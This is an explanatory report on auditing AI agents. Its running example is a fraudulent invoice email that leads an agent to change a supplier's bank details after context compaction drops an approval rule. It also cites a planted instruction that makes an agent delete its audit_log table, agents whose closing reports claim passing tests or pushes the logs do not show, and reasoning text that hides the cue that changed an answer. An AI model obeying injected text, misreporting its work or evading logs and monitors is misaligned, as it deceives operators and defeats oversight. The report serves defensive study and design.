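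Most of these records take little time to write and little space to store. In 20,000 trials of Shah and Kathrotia's software, the median time to write one ranged from 12.5 to 81.6 millionths of a second, and a record averaged 524 bytes. At that size, the invoice agent's 24,000 entries a day would take up about 13 megabytes, plus the full text, which the harness stores separately. Checking whether a summary that rewords a rule still expresses it takes more computation, because it requires another call to a model.

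### How much compaction loses

Compaction should have its own log record because harnesses often lose instructions at that step. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted message asked it to continue but did not authorize any deletions, and the agent deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

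The summaries kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost the instruction (37 percent) and in 2 of the 25 that kept it (8 percent). When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

A larger test used 15 constraints placed in long contexts from chats, tool use and web research. On average, the compaction methods kept 17 percent of the constraints, but the rates varied widely. Keeping only the last five turns preserved almost none, because the constraints were at the start. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7 and 98 percent, depending on the material. Most methods did better when the constraint came later, and shorter contexts also helped. Marking a constraint as important raised one method's rate from 24.4 to 38.3 percent.

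The researchers wrote these constraints themselves and inserted them into mostly unrelated text, which may have made them easier to lose. But the problem also appeared with 126 constraints from real software issues, where no method kept more than 28.6 percent. The figures probably don't apply to standing instructions that a harness resends in full with every call, because compaction never touches them. A company should find out which of its rules its harness resends this way.

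Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested a way to preserve users' constraints through compaction. A small model reads only the user's messages and copies any constraints into a separate list, which the harness adds to the context after compaction. This kept over 90 percent of the constraints, and the main model complied with them in 93 to 96 percent of test questions, compared with about 54 percent after ordinary compaction.

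The list is also useful as evidence, because comparing it with the summary shows which constraints the summary left out. Shah and Kathrotia recommend compiling the list before any outside text enters the context, so that a malicious email cannot alter it. A harness that receives its compacted history as an encrypted block, as Codex does, cannot make this comparison and would have to rely on adding the list back.

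### Testing the records on 240 runs

The 120 runs with planted faults, described earlier, were half of Shah and Kathrotia's test. The other 120 runs were sound, to show how often each kind of record led to a false alarm. The test also covered ordinary OpenTelemetry spans and a version of the transfer records without model checks. Converted from percentages to runs, the results were:

| Record | Faulty runs detected | False alarms in sound runs | Faults traced to the exact step |
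|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans for generative AI | 28 of 120 | 42 of 120 | 13 of 120 |
| Tool calls only | 20 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 20 of 120 |
| Transfer records without model checks | 110 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
| Full transfer records | 118 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 118 of 120 |

The spans had no lasting record of approvals, so the analysis raised many false alarms about actions that someone had approved. At the invoice company, the same gap could put every properly approved change of bank details on the list of suspicious changes.

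Shah and Kathrotia then removed parts of their record to see which mattered most. Without the links between pieces of content, the analysis found the exact step in 58 runs instead of 118. It found the step in 78 runs without the approvals and cache IDs, and in 100 without the comparisons before and after each rewrite. A company that can't build everything at once might start with the links, although the ranking partly reflects how many faults of each type the test contained.

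The earlier caution about people testing their own design on faults they chose applies to the whole table. The runs were also controlled, and Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that the design still needs testing on agents in production. Although there were no false alarms in 120 runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 2.5 percent, which would mean ten false alarms a day at 400 cases a day. The spans represent only one configuration, and a company that recorded message content and added its own approval field could probably learn more from them. Nobody has yet measured how reliably a model can spot a missing constraint in real failures.

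### The invoice case as linked records

Suppose the harness loaded the company's rules once, at the start of the run, and a long email thread then forced a compaction. The four original entries become R2, R3, R5 and R6 below, and two new records cover the rule loading and the compaction. Each record would also have the trace ID, a time, and the fields for requester, agent and approver.

| Record | Event | Inputs | Result |
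|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Load request and rules | Clerk's request; rule file, version 12 | T1: "Pay this invoice." T2: "Ask a person before changing bank details." |
| R2 | Read email | Mailbox | T3: outside text with an account ending in 7730 |
| R3 | Read invoice | Attachment | T4: outside text with an account ending in 2291 |
| R4 | Compaction | T1, T2, T3, T4 | T5: summary. Constraints before: T2. Constraints after: none |
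| R5 | Update supplier | T5; the new account number also appears in T3 | Account changed from 2291 to 7730. Approval expected, none received |
| R6 | Create payment | T5 and the result of R5 | 18,400 euros to the account ending in 7730 |

The finance director can now work backward from R6. The money went to the account entered at R5. That account number appears in the email but not in the invoice, which still has the old one. The summary was the only text the model had about the case at R5, and R4 shows that the rule was in the compaction's input but not in its output.

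This eliminates one of the four explanations, that the agent had the rule in its context and ignored it. An approval by phone is still possible, because "none received" covers only approvals that reach the system. The email may well have misled the agent too.

The records also don't prove that the agent would have asked someone if the summary had kept the rule. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted nothing in 47 of the 75 sessions that had lost the instruction, and it deleted emails in two of the 25 that had kept it.

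The entry "constraints after: none" is a model's judgment from comparing the summary with the list, so the harness should save that model's prompt and answer for an auditor to check. The harness could also have acted on the result, as in Shah and Kathrotia's design, where a fixed rule blocks or repairs any summary that has lost a constraint. That would have put the rule about bank details back into the context before the agent reached R5.

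## Recording the agent's reasons, and how far to believe them

The six linked records for the invoice case show where the new account number came from and where the rule about bank details dropped out, but none of them gives the agent's reason for the change. The harness could have saved a reason from any of four places:

| Source | When the model writes it | Cost | Who can read it | How it can mislead |
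|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | Before an answer or a tool call | Can be long, and the provider charges for all of it | The provider; customers usually get a summary or nothing | It can leave out what influenced the model, or justify a choice already made |
| Plan | Before the work, or between steps | A few sentences | Anyone with the log | The agent may abandon it |
| Reason field | As part of a tool call, before the tool runs | A sentence or two on every call | Anyone with the log | The model can write a plausible reason for a bad call |
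| Closing report | After the last step | A few sentences | The user, who may read nothing else | It leaves out most steps and can claim results that nobody checked |

The model writes all four, so none is independent of the behaviour it describes, but it writes them at different times. If the harness saves a reason before the tool runs, the model cannot adjust it to fit the result, the way it can in a closing report.

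### What providers return to customers

Reasoning text could reveal the most about how the model reached a decision, but most customers can no longer read it. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* still listed one model that returned its full reasoning, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claude 4 models returned a summary, and customers who needed the full text had to contact the sales team.

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the current documentation, no setting now returns the raw reasoning. Customers have three main options:

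- `summarized` returns a summary, which a separate model writes.
- `omitted` returns an empty text field. It is the default on Claude 5 and later models, and on Opus 4.7 and 4.8.
- `updates`, still in beta, leaves the reasoning empty but returns short notes that some models write between tool calls about what they found and what they will do next.

The customer pays for the full reasoning in every case. OpenAI's Codex also receives a summary and an encrypted block. OpenAI can read the raw text, as its investigators did after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

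Outside evaluators sometimes get more of a model's reasoning than customers do. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that developers in a pilot assessment gave raw reasoning to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Google DeepMind has said it may grant similar access for a specific assurance purpose. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can save the full reasoning text without anyone's permission.

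Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company encrypts the reasoning because competitors could train their own models on the text and because it can contain private information.

If the invoice company uses a recent Claude model and doesn't change the setting, its log will have an empty string where the reasoning should be. Such gaps seem to be common. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*. Only 670 sessions (11.5 percent) contained any reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters.

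An empty entry can also have several causes. When the display setting is `omitted`, the provider returns a reasoning block that has no text. If the model skipped reasoning because the request was simple, there is no block. If the provider withheld part of the reasoning for safety, it returns a block of a different type. A harness that saves only the text loses these distinctions, so it should also save the block type and the display setting.

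When the harness sends an encrypted reasoning block back, the server decrypts it for the model. On most recent Claude models, reasoning from earlier turns stays in the context by default. The company's saved copy of the context can therefore contain text that the model could read but the company cannot. The earlier finding that the bank-details rule was missing from the context at the time of the update holds only if the harness dropped the older reasoning blocks during compaction.

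On its newest models, Anthropic also checks that nothing before a reasoning block has changed. An investigator who wants to delete one sentence of the email and rerun the step may therefore have to remove the saved reasoning too. The rerun would then differ from the original by more than the deleted sentence.

### Requiring a reason for each call

A company that can't get the reasoning text can ask for a reason in a place it controls. Monperrus, a software engineering researcher, built a coding agent whose command tool has three mandatory arguments: the command, the type of action and the reason for it. The model must choose the type from a list of seven:

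- collecting information
- changing something as part of the task
- testing a hypothesis
- verifying finished work
- setting up
- reverting an earlier change
- cleaning up temporary files

If the type is missing or the reason is shorter than 20 characters, the harness does not run the command and returns an error for the model to fix. When the type is "testing a hypothesis", the reason must also include the belief being tested and what would refute it.

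The type adds information that the command doesn't contain. A programmer might run the same test suite to find out whether a suspected fault exists or to confirm a finished repair, and the log of commands would be identical. The harness can also check the type against the command. If the model labels a call as collecting information but the command deletes a file, the harness can refuse the call without analyzing the task.

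In one of Monperrus's examples, an agent had to count the distinct customers in a set of orders, and it wrote in a reason field that there should be four. The correct number was seven, because the instructions asked for customers across all orders. The commands alone did not show this mistaken belief, but the reason field did, one call before the run ended, so a supervisor who read the reasons could have caught it.

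Monperrus acknowledges that a stated reason is "a claim about an intention, not evidence of one", and that the checks would not stop a model from inventing plausible reasons. He demonstrates the design on a few small tasks but does not test the same agent without reason fields, so it's unclear whether the fields change how well an agent works.

The expense is small. Each of his log entries takes about 200 bytes, so the invoice agent, making four tool calls a case and 1,600 a day, would add about 0.3 megabytes of logs daily. There is also a charge for generating the text.

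A field that asks for the purpose of the call is probably safer than one that asks the model to copy out its thoughts. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes classifiers that target attempts to extract the model's summarized thinking, and on several recent models the provider may refuse a request for internal reasoning in the reply. The invoice company could also require the ID of the approval behind any change of bank details, which, unlike a written explanation, can be checked against the approval system.

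Another option is to ask for reasons shortly after the event. *Experiments on agent decision observability*, by a developer who writes as hazbeen, describes a prototype that prompts the model about every six events to look back and identify any decision it made. For the invoice agent's 24,000 entries a day, that would mean about 4,000 extra model calls. The developer hasn't tested the prototype on sessions of more than 1,000 records. The outcome is also already in the model's context when it explains the decision, so these reasons are weaker evidence than those in a mandatory field.

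### Does reasoning text reveal what drove the answer?

Researchers often test this by planting a hint:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue added, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is B.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to B.
4. Check whether the reasoning text mentions the note.

In the remaining cases, the note probably caused the change, so a complete account of the decision would mention it. Answers also vary by chance, so testers need to ask many questions.

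*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) used this method. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39 percent of the time. In most cases, reading the text would not have revealed what changed the answer.

Test results also depend on whether the tester checks the reasoning text or the final answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) searched both for mentions of the hint in 12 models, using keywords such as "professor". The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning text about 87.5 percent of the time, but in their final answers only about 28.6 percent. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero. These figures are approximate because a text can contain a keyword without admitting that the hint mattered.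 They therefore don't show that reasoning has become three times as revealing since 2025. But a company that logs only final messages would probably miss many acknowledgments.

The hint method detects one kind of failure, in which the model's written reasoning justifies an answer that something else had already determined. Davies and Bearman describe two others, and no single test covers all three. A model may need to write at length to reach its answer even though the words don't describe its computation, or the wording may carry information that an ordinary reader wouldn't notice.

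Removing or changing some of the written steps can test whether the answer depends on them. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested individual reasoning steps in 16 models on judging the sentiment of short texts and solving maths problems. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, a step was necessary less than 18 percent of the time. Some of these tasks are easy enough to answer without writing anything down, so the steps may have been accurate but unnecessary. Copying an account number from an email into a form is also easy, so the text an agent writes while doing it may be just as unnecessary.

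Reasoning text can also be open about a decision and still mislead someone who doesn't know the task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined cases in which a model was instructed to represent a source document faithfully. In 65.1 percent of Claude Sonnet's reasoning texts, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. That looks responsible unless the reader knows about the instruction. GPT-4o, an older model, more often discussed the document's structure and never mentioned that it was overriding the content. The harness should therefore store each reason with the instruction it was meant to serve.

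### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability here means how well a reader can infer a model's behaviour from its reasoning text.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Astra performs a task and a second model answers a question about what Astra did. Some tests use planted hints. In others, the question is which steps Astra took to solve a problem, or whether its output has a certain property, such as a workaround for a coding constraint. The second model sees only the reasoning text, only the actions and final answer, or everything.

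The score multiplies two rates: how often the second model detects the behaviour when it occurred, and how often it correctly reports that the behaviour didn't occur. A model that detects 80 percent of influenced answers and clears 90 percent of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A model that flags every answer scores zero because it clears none of the uninfluenced ones.

When the second model saw only the reasoning text, it scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of text. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra's shorter reasoning, which often left out the relevant evidence and was empty or nearly empty more often than Sol's. In several tests, the difference mostly disappeared when Astra and Sol had both written longer texts of similar length.

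It remained in two tests, one on health questions and one on destructive actions. The planted cue shifted Astra's answers, but the text contained what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". In the health test, Astra's final answers mentioned the cue more often than its predecessor's did, which is the opposite of the usual pattern in *Lie to Me*. This is a good reason to log both the reasoning and the final answer.

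Reasoning text alone may also not show that a user approved an action. In a test of whether Astra obtained consent, the model sometimes relied on an approval that the user gave in a later message, which a reader with only the reasoning couldn't see. Some of the apparent failures were therefore errors in the test. The invoice company would make the same kind of error if it judged approvals from the agent's reasoning instead of from the approval system.

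These results come from OpenAI's own tests, and outsiders cannot repeat them without the raw text. OpenAI also reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions, so the decline shows only that the model's reasoning reveals less, not that the model behaves worse. Results also differ across the industry. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, harder to monitor than earlier ones but still legible, while Anthropic found less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models in internal tests.

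### Plans and reports compared with the log

Most developers who use coding agents will read the agent's closing report, whatever else the log contains. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of the agent's work these reports cover. They studied 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection recorded by developers working in their own code. The sessions contained 355,942 tool calls across 205 repositories. Claude Code accounted for 82.9 percent of the sessions.

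They compared the agent's stated plan, the log of tool calls and the final report. A small Claude model split each plan into single steps and each report into single claims. Software then sorted the planned steps, logged actions and claims into six types, such as reading, writing and running a command. If a claim named a file or command, rules matched it to log entries. The small model judged most of the other claims.

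| Measure | How they computed it | Sessions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Share of log entries that no claim in the report refers to | 5,115 | 0.906 |
| Recoverability | How well a model with only the report could reconstruct the types of action in the log, from 0 to 1 | 5,289 | 0.202 |
| Divergence | 1 − (planned steps found in the log in the same order ÷ all planned steps) | 2,646 | 0.357 |
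| Repair | Share of the report's steps found in order in the plan − share found in order in the log | 2,327 | 0.105 |

On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. The figure is low partly because each claim could match only one action, so "I updated all twelve files" would count as one. The median session had 59 actions and four claims, so a typical report could cover no more than 7 percent of the actions. The figure shows that reports are short, which is reasonable for a summary, but not that they leave out what matters.

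However, the omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a reader cannot treat an incomplete report as a sign that something went wrong.

Suppose an invoice agent plans to read the invoice, ask finance and pay, but the log shows that it read the invoice, updated the supplier and paid. Two of the three planned steps are in the log, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. If the report lists reading the invoice, asking finance and paying, all three reported steps are in the plan but only two are in the log, so repair is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Positive repair means that the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

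The median repair across the sessions was zero, and 38.7 percent of sessions had a positive repair. But repair rose with divergence (a rank correlation of 0.55), even after the researchers controlled for the lengths of the plan, log and report. Reports tended to match the log when agents followed their plans, but leaned back toward the plan when agents departed from it. An auditor should therefore be most careful with a report when the log differs from the plan. The study can't establish why this happens, and its measure is coarse because each report has only about four claims.

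How often the claims were true is less certain. In one check, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the small model's verdicts with hand coding of 99 claims. According to the hand coding, the log supported 36 of them, while the model accepted 66. Agreement was so poor that the researchers draw no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35.3 percent of claims in the whole collection lacked support. The 36 out of 99 isn't a general rate either, because they chose the sample to cover each type of verdict.

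The individual cases are still useful. In one, the agent reported "All tests pass" but had only read and searched files. In another, the agent claimed to have pushed changes to a shared repository, but the log contained no such command. A claim the log doesn't support may still be true. The tests could have passed in an earlier session, for example, but this session's log contains no evidence that they did.

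The findings cover only coding agents, mostly from one product, and the divergence results cover only sessions in which the agent stated a plan. In the 535 sessions that had both a task list and a plan in prose, the two overlapped little. A company that logs plans should record when the agent wrote each one and which earlier plan it replaced.

### Evidence or lead?

These results could justify ignoring stated reasons. A model can leave out the cue that changed its answer and give another convincing reason, and a reviewer who accepts it may stop investigating. The danger is greater in the invoice case because the fraudster can supply the reason. If the email claims that finance has confirmed the new account, the model may copy that claim into its reason field, and an auditor who treated the field as evidence of approval would be relying on the fraudster's claim.

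However, OpenAI found that a second model with access to the reasoning text detected behaviour substantially better than one with only the actions, even though the text is incomplete. A specific reason can also be informative when it is wrong, like the customer count in Monperrus's example.

The two positions mostly concern different uses of a stated reason. An investigator checking whether someone approved an action should give the agent's stated reason no weight, because the approval system records that directly. When the investigator wants to know why the agent acted, the reason can help them decide what to check first. An admission such as "there is no approval, but the payment is urgent" deserves immediate attention. If no such admission appears, the investigator has learned very little, since the reasoning may be short, summarized or empty.

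Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, offer a systematic way to do the checking. They split a task into separate requirements and ask three yes-or-no questions about each one at every step:

- Does the agent's next action treat the requirement as settled?
- Do the agent's own statements or tool inputs support it?
- Does anything that a tool returned support it?

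Every "yes" answer must point to an entry in the trace. In the paper's tests, human and automated raters judged explanations based on this method more faithful to the trace than those a model wrote directly from the trace.

A payment control would need stricter rules than those of Vineis and colleagues, who class a requirement as consistent with the evidence even when only the agent's own statements support it. They also count tool output as outside evidence, so a fraudulent email returned by a tool would qualify. Their method aims to show whether an agent's behaviour matched the information it had, not whether that information was true.

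### Checking the invoice agent's reason

Suppose the update tool had required a reason, and the model wrote: "Supplier sent new bank details and finance has confirmed them. Updating the record so that I can pay the invoice." Suppose also that the email included a line about finance having confirmed the account. The finance director can split the reason into three claims and compare each with the records:

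| Claim | What the records show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier sent new bank details | R2 has an email with the account ending in 7730. The invoice in R3 still has 2291. | The email asked for the change, but the records don't prove that the supplier sent it. |
| Finance has confirmed them | R5 has "approval expected, none received". The only matching text is the line in the email. | Unsupported, though a confirmation by phone would leave no entry. |
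| The agent had to update the record to pay | The accounts system already had 2291, the account on the invoice. | Contradicted. The agent could have paid the existing account. |

The closing report from the first section, "Updated bank details as requested by supplier", would have given her less to check, because it doesn't mention finance and so contains no claim about approval.

The rule about asking a person is also missing from the reason. This fits the compaction record, R4, in which the summary had lost the rule, but a model can leave out a rule it has. Finding the rule in the reason would be more informative, because it would cast doubt on R4. Either the model that compared the summary with the list of constraints would have made a mistake, or the rule would have reached the agent another way, perhaps in an encrypted reasoning block.

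The director's next step is to ask finance whether anyone confirmed the account, and to call the supplier on a number the company already had. If nobody did, the similarity between the agent's stated reason and the line in the email suggests that the line influenced the agent. The operator could test this by rerunning the task several times with the line and several times without it.

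## Storing the record against tampering, loss and privacy breaches

The finance director tested the agent's stated reason against records R2 to R5, which helps only if nobody has changed those records since they were written. Someone who wanted to hide a missed approval could change "approval expected, none received" to "approved". An agent may also be able to damage its own log. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a planted instruction that makes an agent delete a database table called `audit_log`. The invoice agent's login should therefore have no access to where the harness stores its records.

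### Four levels of protection

Nian and colleagues rank log protection on four levels. Two of the levels use a hash or a digital signature. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from content. Only the holder of a secret key can create a digital signature, but anyone can check it. The last column below considers each level against an administrator who controls the company's storage.

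| Level | Protection | What the administrator could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | An ordinary file or database table | Change any entry unnoticed |
| 1: append-only | The storage system refuses to delete or reorder entries | Get around the storage controls and leave no sign of it in the entries |
| 2: hash-chained | Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it | Change an entry and recompute every later hash |
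| 3: signed | Entries or batches also have a digital signature | The same, if the administrator has the signing key |

The levels describe the technique, not who controls it. If the company holds the signing key, a signed log protects well against outsiders but offers little protection against the company itself. A company also can't raise the level retroactively. If it signs last year's log today, the signature only covers changes made from today on, and someone may already have edited the entries.

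### A chain of three entries

*halo-record*, an open-source package for recording what agents do, computes each hash from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. For the first entry, it uses 64 zeros as the previous hash. The package's hash function, SHA-256, takes too long to compute by hand, so the example below instead multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the number in the entry, and keeps the last three digits.

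| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read invoice: account 2291 | 31 × 0 + 2,291 = 2,291 | 291 |
| 2. Update supplier: account 7730 | 31 × 291 + 7,730 = 16,751 | 751 |
| 3. Create payment: 18,400 euros | 31 × 751 + 18,400 = 41,681 | 681 |

Suppose someone changes the account in entry 2 to 2291 to hide the change in bank details. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets 31 × 291 + 2,291 = 11,312, whose last three digits, 312, don't match the stored 751. If the forger replaces 751 with 312, the hash stored in entry 3 is then wrong, because it should now be 072.

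It is easy to find different contents that give the same result with this toy function. For example, an account ending in 8730 would also give 751. But nobody knows a practical way to find two different contents with the same SHA-256 hash.

But the forger can also replace 681 with 072. All three entries then pass the check, because computing a hash requires no secret. In *Show HN*, the post announcing halo-record, a commenter replying to brian_kuan correctly objected that someone who holds the whole chain could edit it and recompute the hashes. The project's page claims that a chain the operator holds proves that nobody edited it, which is too strong unless someone else has a copy of an earlier hash.

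Changes to the log's format can also cause false alarms. *waxseal*, a similar package, describes a production system that added fields to its hash calculation without marking which version each entry used. Every old entry then failed verification. The invoice company would risk the same failure when it adds an approval field, so each entry should include its format version.

The chain should also cover the files that entries refer to. R1 names version 12 of the rule file, and if someone could replace that file unnoticed, an intact R1 would point to the wrong rule. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording prompts, tool descriptions and safety policies as versioned items, along with who made each change and when. Storing the rule file's hash in R1 would connect R1 to the record of that file version.

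### Missing and false entries

A chain can also pass the check when entries are missing. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test in which the check caught forged signatures and changes to an entry's model, time, tool and other fields. The check didn't catch entries deleted from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. In the example, deleting the payment leaves two entries whose hashes, 291 and 751, are both correct.

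A hash chain also doesn't show that an entry was true. If the model falsely writes "finance has confirmed the new account", the harness can still hash and sign that sentence, and the signature proves only that the harness stored it.

To help detect deletions and rewrites, halo-record can send an outside witness the number of entries and the latest hash at regular intervals, in this case 3 and 681. If someone deletes the payment, the count falls to 2. If someone rewrites entry 2 and recomputes the rest, the latest hash becomes 072. Either way, the record no longer matches the values the witness holds. The witness never receives any supplier's data.

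The witness has to be outside the operator's control. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* notes that a witness run by the operator proves nothing to the operator's customers. The invoice company could ask its external auditor to hold the two numbers. Other arrangements require trust in the operator of a public log, a timestamping service, or a blockchain that has to keep running (*Agent Flight Recorder*, 2026). Brian Kuan, who wrote halo-record, has a commercial interest in the argument for an outside witness because he plans to fund halo-record by selling a witness service, but the argument holds whoever provides the service.

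Entries written since the last report to the witness remain exposed to tampering. If the invoice agent writes its 24,000 entries over eight hours and the harness reports hourly, an administrator could rewrite up to 3,000 of them without contradicting the witness's record. Kuan points out that an operator can't skip a report unnoticed.

A witness also can't detect an event that the harness never logged, because the count never included it. To find such gaps, the company has to compare the log with an independent source, such as the accounts system's own list of changes. *Mandato* (2026) plans a test of this kind. The test would restart the logging software and interrupt its connections while an agent works, then measure what share of the calls that reached the tools were also logged. The target is 100 percent, and the paper treats any gap as a defect. For high-risk actions, the safest design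 is for the harness to block the action if it can't write the log entry first.

Even a witnessed chain only detects a loss. Restoring the entries requires a second copy, preferably under a different administrator.

### The cost of signing and hashing

Aegis, the tool-call firewall, signs each record and adds it to a hash chain. Yuan and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds on a local deployment, with five percent of calls taking longer than 14.7 milliseconds and one percent longer than 23.1. Because the deployment was local, these figures don't show how Aegis performs over a slow network or under heavy load.

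The figure covers extracting text from the call, a round trip to the firewall's server, classifying the call and checking it against policy. Yuan and colleagues didn't time signing and hashing separately, but these steps probably account for little of the total. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports that a signature takes about 0.1 milliseconds and extending a hash chain takes less than 0.015 milliseconds.

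Saving the entry to a database may take longer than the cryptography. In *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), a hash-chained write took about 0.05 milliseconds in memory, while database writes in a working product took a median of 6.34 milliseconds across only 20 measurements. Even at Aegis's 8.3 milliseconds per call, logging the invoice agent's 1,600 daily tool calls would add about 13 seconds of waiting a day.

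Aegis doesn't record calls that bypass its software, so a tool that the agent can reach by another route would leave no entry.

### Proof without content

Hashes and witnesses protect a record whether or not anyone can read it. That creates a conflict for the builder, because the easiest way to protect personal data is to leave out the content that an investigator needs.

halo-record never stores the raw arguments of a tool call. It stores a hash and a redacted summary, using pattern matching to remove common formats of secrets and personal data. *Governed MCP* (2026) keeps even less, with only a hash of the arguments alongside the time, agent, tool and decision. Either log could prove that nobody had altered the entry for the bank-details change, but with the hash alone nobody could read the new account number.

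The choice of format determines which questions about the payment the finance director can still answer:

| Stored form | Which document contained the new account number? | Did the email claim that finance had agreed? | Was the rule in the context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Redacted text | Only if each account number has its own placeholder | Yes, if the redaction left that line in | Yes |
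| Hashes only | Only if the harness hashed the number separately | Only with an exact copy of the email from elsewhere | Only if the harness hashed the rule separately |
| Encrypted full text | Yes, with the key | Yes, with the key | Yes, with the key |

Redaction can remove too little or too much. Pattern matching can recognize an account number, but it will miss "Ms Weber is on sick leave until March", which has no fixed format and is more sensitive. If it replaces account numbers 2291 and 7730 with the same placeholder, it removes the difference that exposed the problem. Separate placeholders, such as "account A" and "account B", would preserve the difference without revealing either number.

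Hashing a short value, such as an account number, gives less privacy than it seems to. If a company has 2,000 suppliers, anyone with the supplier list can hash every account number on it and look for a match in the log. Including a secret key in the hash calculation prevents this, as long as the key is stored separately from the log.

For the invoice company, encrypted full text with controlled access is probably the best choice. The fields that auditors use routinely, such as times, approval decisions and IDs, can stay readable, while opening an email or a saved context requires a key. The company should give each case a different key, so it can show a supplier or a court one case without exposing the others. It should also log every use of a key. Encryption adds the risk of losing a key, which would make the evidence encrypted with it permanently unreadable.

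Encryption also lets content be deleted without breaking the chain. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), each entry's hash covers the decision and a fingerprint of the content, but not the encrypted text. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted text, marks the entry as redacted and adds the deletion to the chain. An auditor can still verify that the decision took place, but can no longer read the deleted content. Somebody could still work out a short value, such as an account number, by guessing it and checking it against the fingerprint, so the fingerprint needs a secret key as well.

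### Sampling discards the cases an audit needs

Engineers who monitor performance often keep only a sample of traces. A one percent sample of the invoice agent's runs would be enough to estimate how long a typical case takes, but it would contain only about three of the 300 changes of bank details an auditor might have to check.

Many monitoring systems choose which traces to keep after the run ends, and favor those with errors or long delays. This works well for finding software faults, but such a system would probably have discarded the trace of the fraudulent case, because every call returned "success" at normal speed.

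The company can sample timings and status messages but should keep every entry about a payment, an approval or a change of bank details, along with the texts behind them. It should sample before entries join the hash chain. Otherwise, a verifier can't tell whether a missing entry was sampled out or deleted by somebody.

### How long to keep prompts and employee activity

The model provider's copy isn't a reliable backup, because providers set their own retention periods, which can vary by product and contract. The company should check the period in its contract and save whatever it expects to need.

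The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and to keep that data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose requires. It doesn't set a fixed number of days for keeping prompts or logs. People can ask a company to erase their data, with exceptions including data the company must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with these principles, but they don't work out a solution.

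The invoice log contains personal data about employees and suppliers' staff. It shows which cases employee 214 assigned, what she typed, and how quickly an approver responded. The company may have a good reason to keep this data to check its payment controls, but using it to rank clerks by speed would be a different purpose and would need its own justification. Employees also have a right to know about the logging, and national law may add conditions. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say in introducing systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

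Different parts of the record can therefore be kept for different periods. If the auditor reviews each calendar year during the first three months of the next, the company needs to keep January's approvals for about 15 months. It may be able to delete the text of routine emails sooner, while keeping the text of emails that led to changes of bank details for the full period. When a dispute begins, the company should suspend deletion for the cases involved. Any legal minimum retention period still applies.

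### A year's storage for the invoice agent

Storage is cheap enough that the company has little reason to discard evidence. This estimate assumes 250 working days, 400 cases a day and five model calls per case, one for each of the four tool calls and one for the closing report. It also assumes an average context of 30,000 tokens, close to Microsoft's sample, at about four bytes per token. Each log entry takes 524 bytes, as in Shah and Kathrotia's test, plus the 512 bytes that *Agent Flight Recorder* measured for its integrity data.

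| Stored item | Calculation | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log entries | 6 million × 1,036 bytes | 6 GB |
| Full context of every model call | 100,000 cases × 5 × 120 KB | 60 GB |
| Emails and invoices | 100,000 cases × 250 KB | 25 GB |

The total is about 91 GB, or 182 GB with a second copy, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. The contexts take up the most space because each repeats most of the one before. If the harness stores each piece of text once and lists the pieces used in each call, the contexts shrink to about 12 GB. This saving would matter far more for an agent that makes 300 model calls in a run. Full contexts of the same size would then take 36 MB per run instead of 0.6 MB.

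### Recovering evidence when the log is missing

Sometimes only the agents' final text survives, for example because someone pasted it into an email. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, tested whether an auditor could still work out which agent wrote which part. Their method, implicit execution tracing, works in three steps:

1. Before the run, each agent gets a secret key.
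2. As an agent writes, software makes some words slightly more likely and others less likely, in a pattern that depends on the key.
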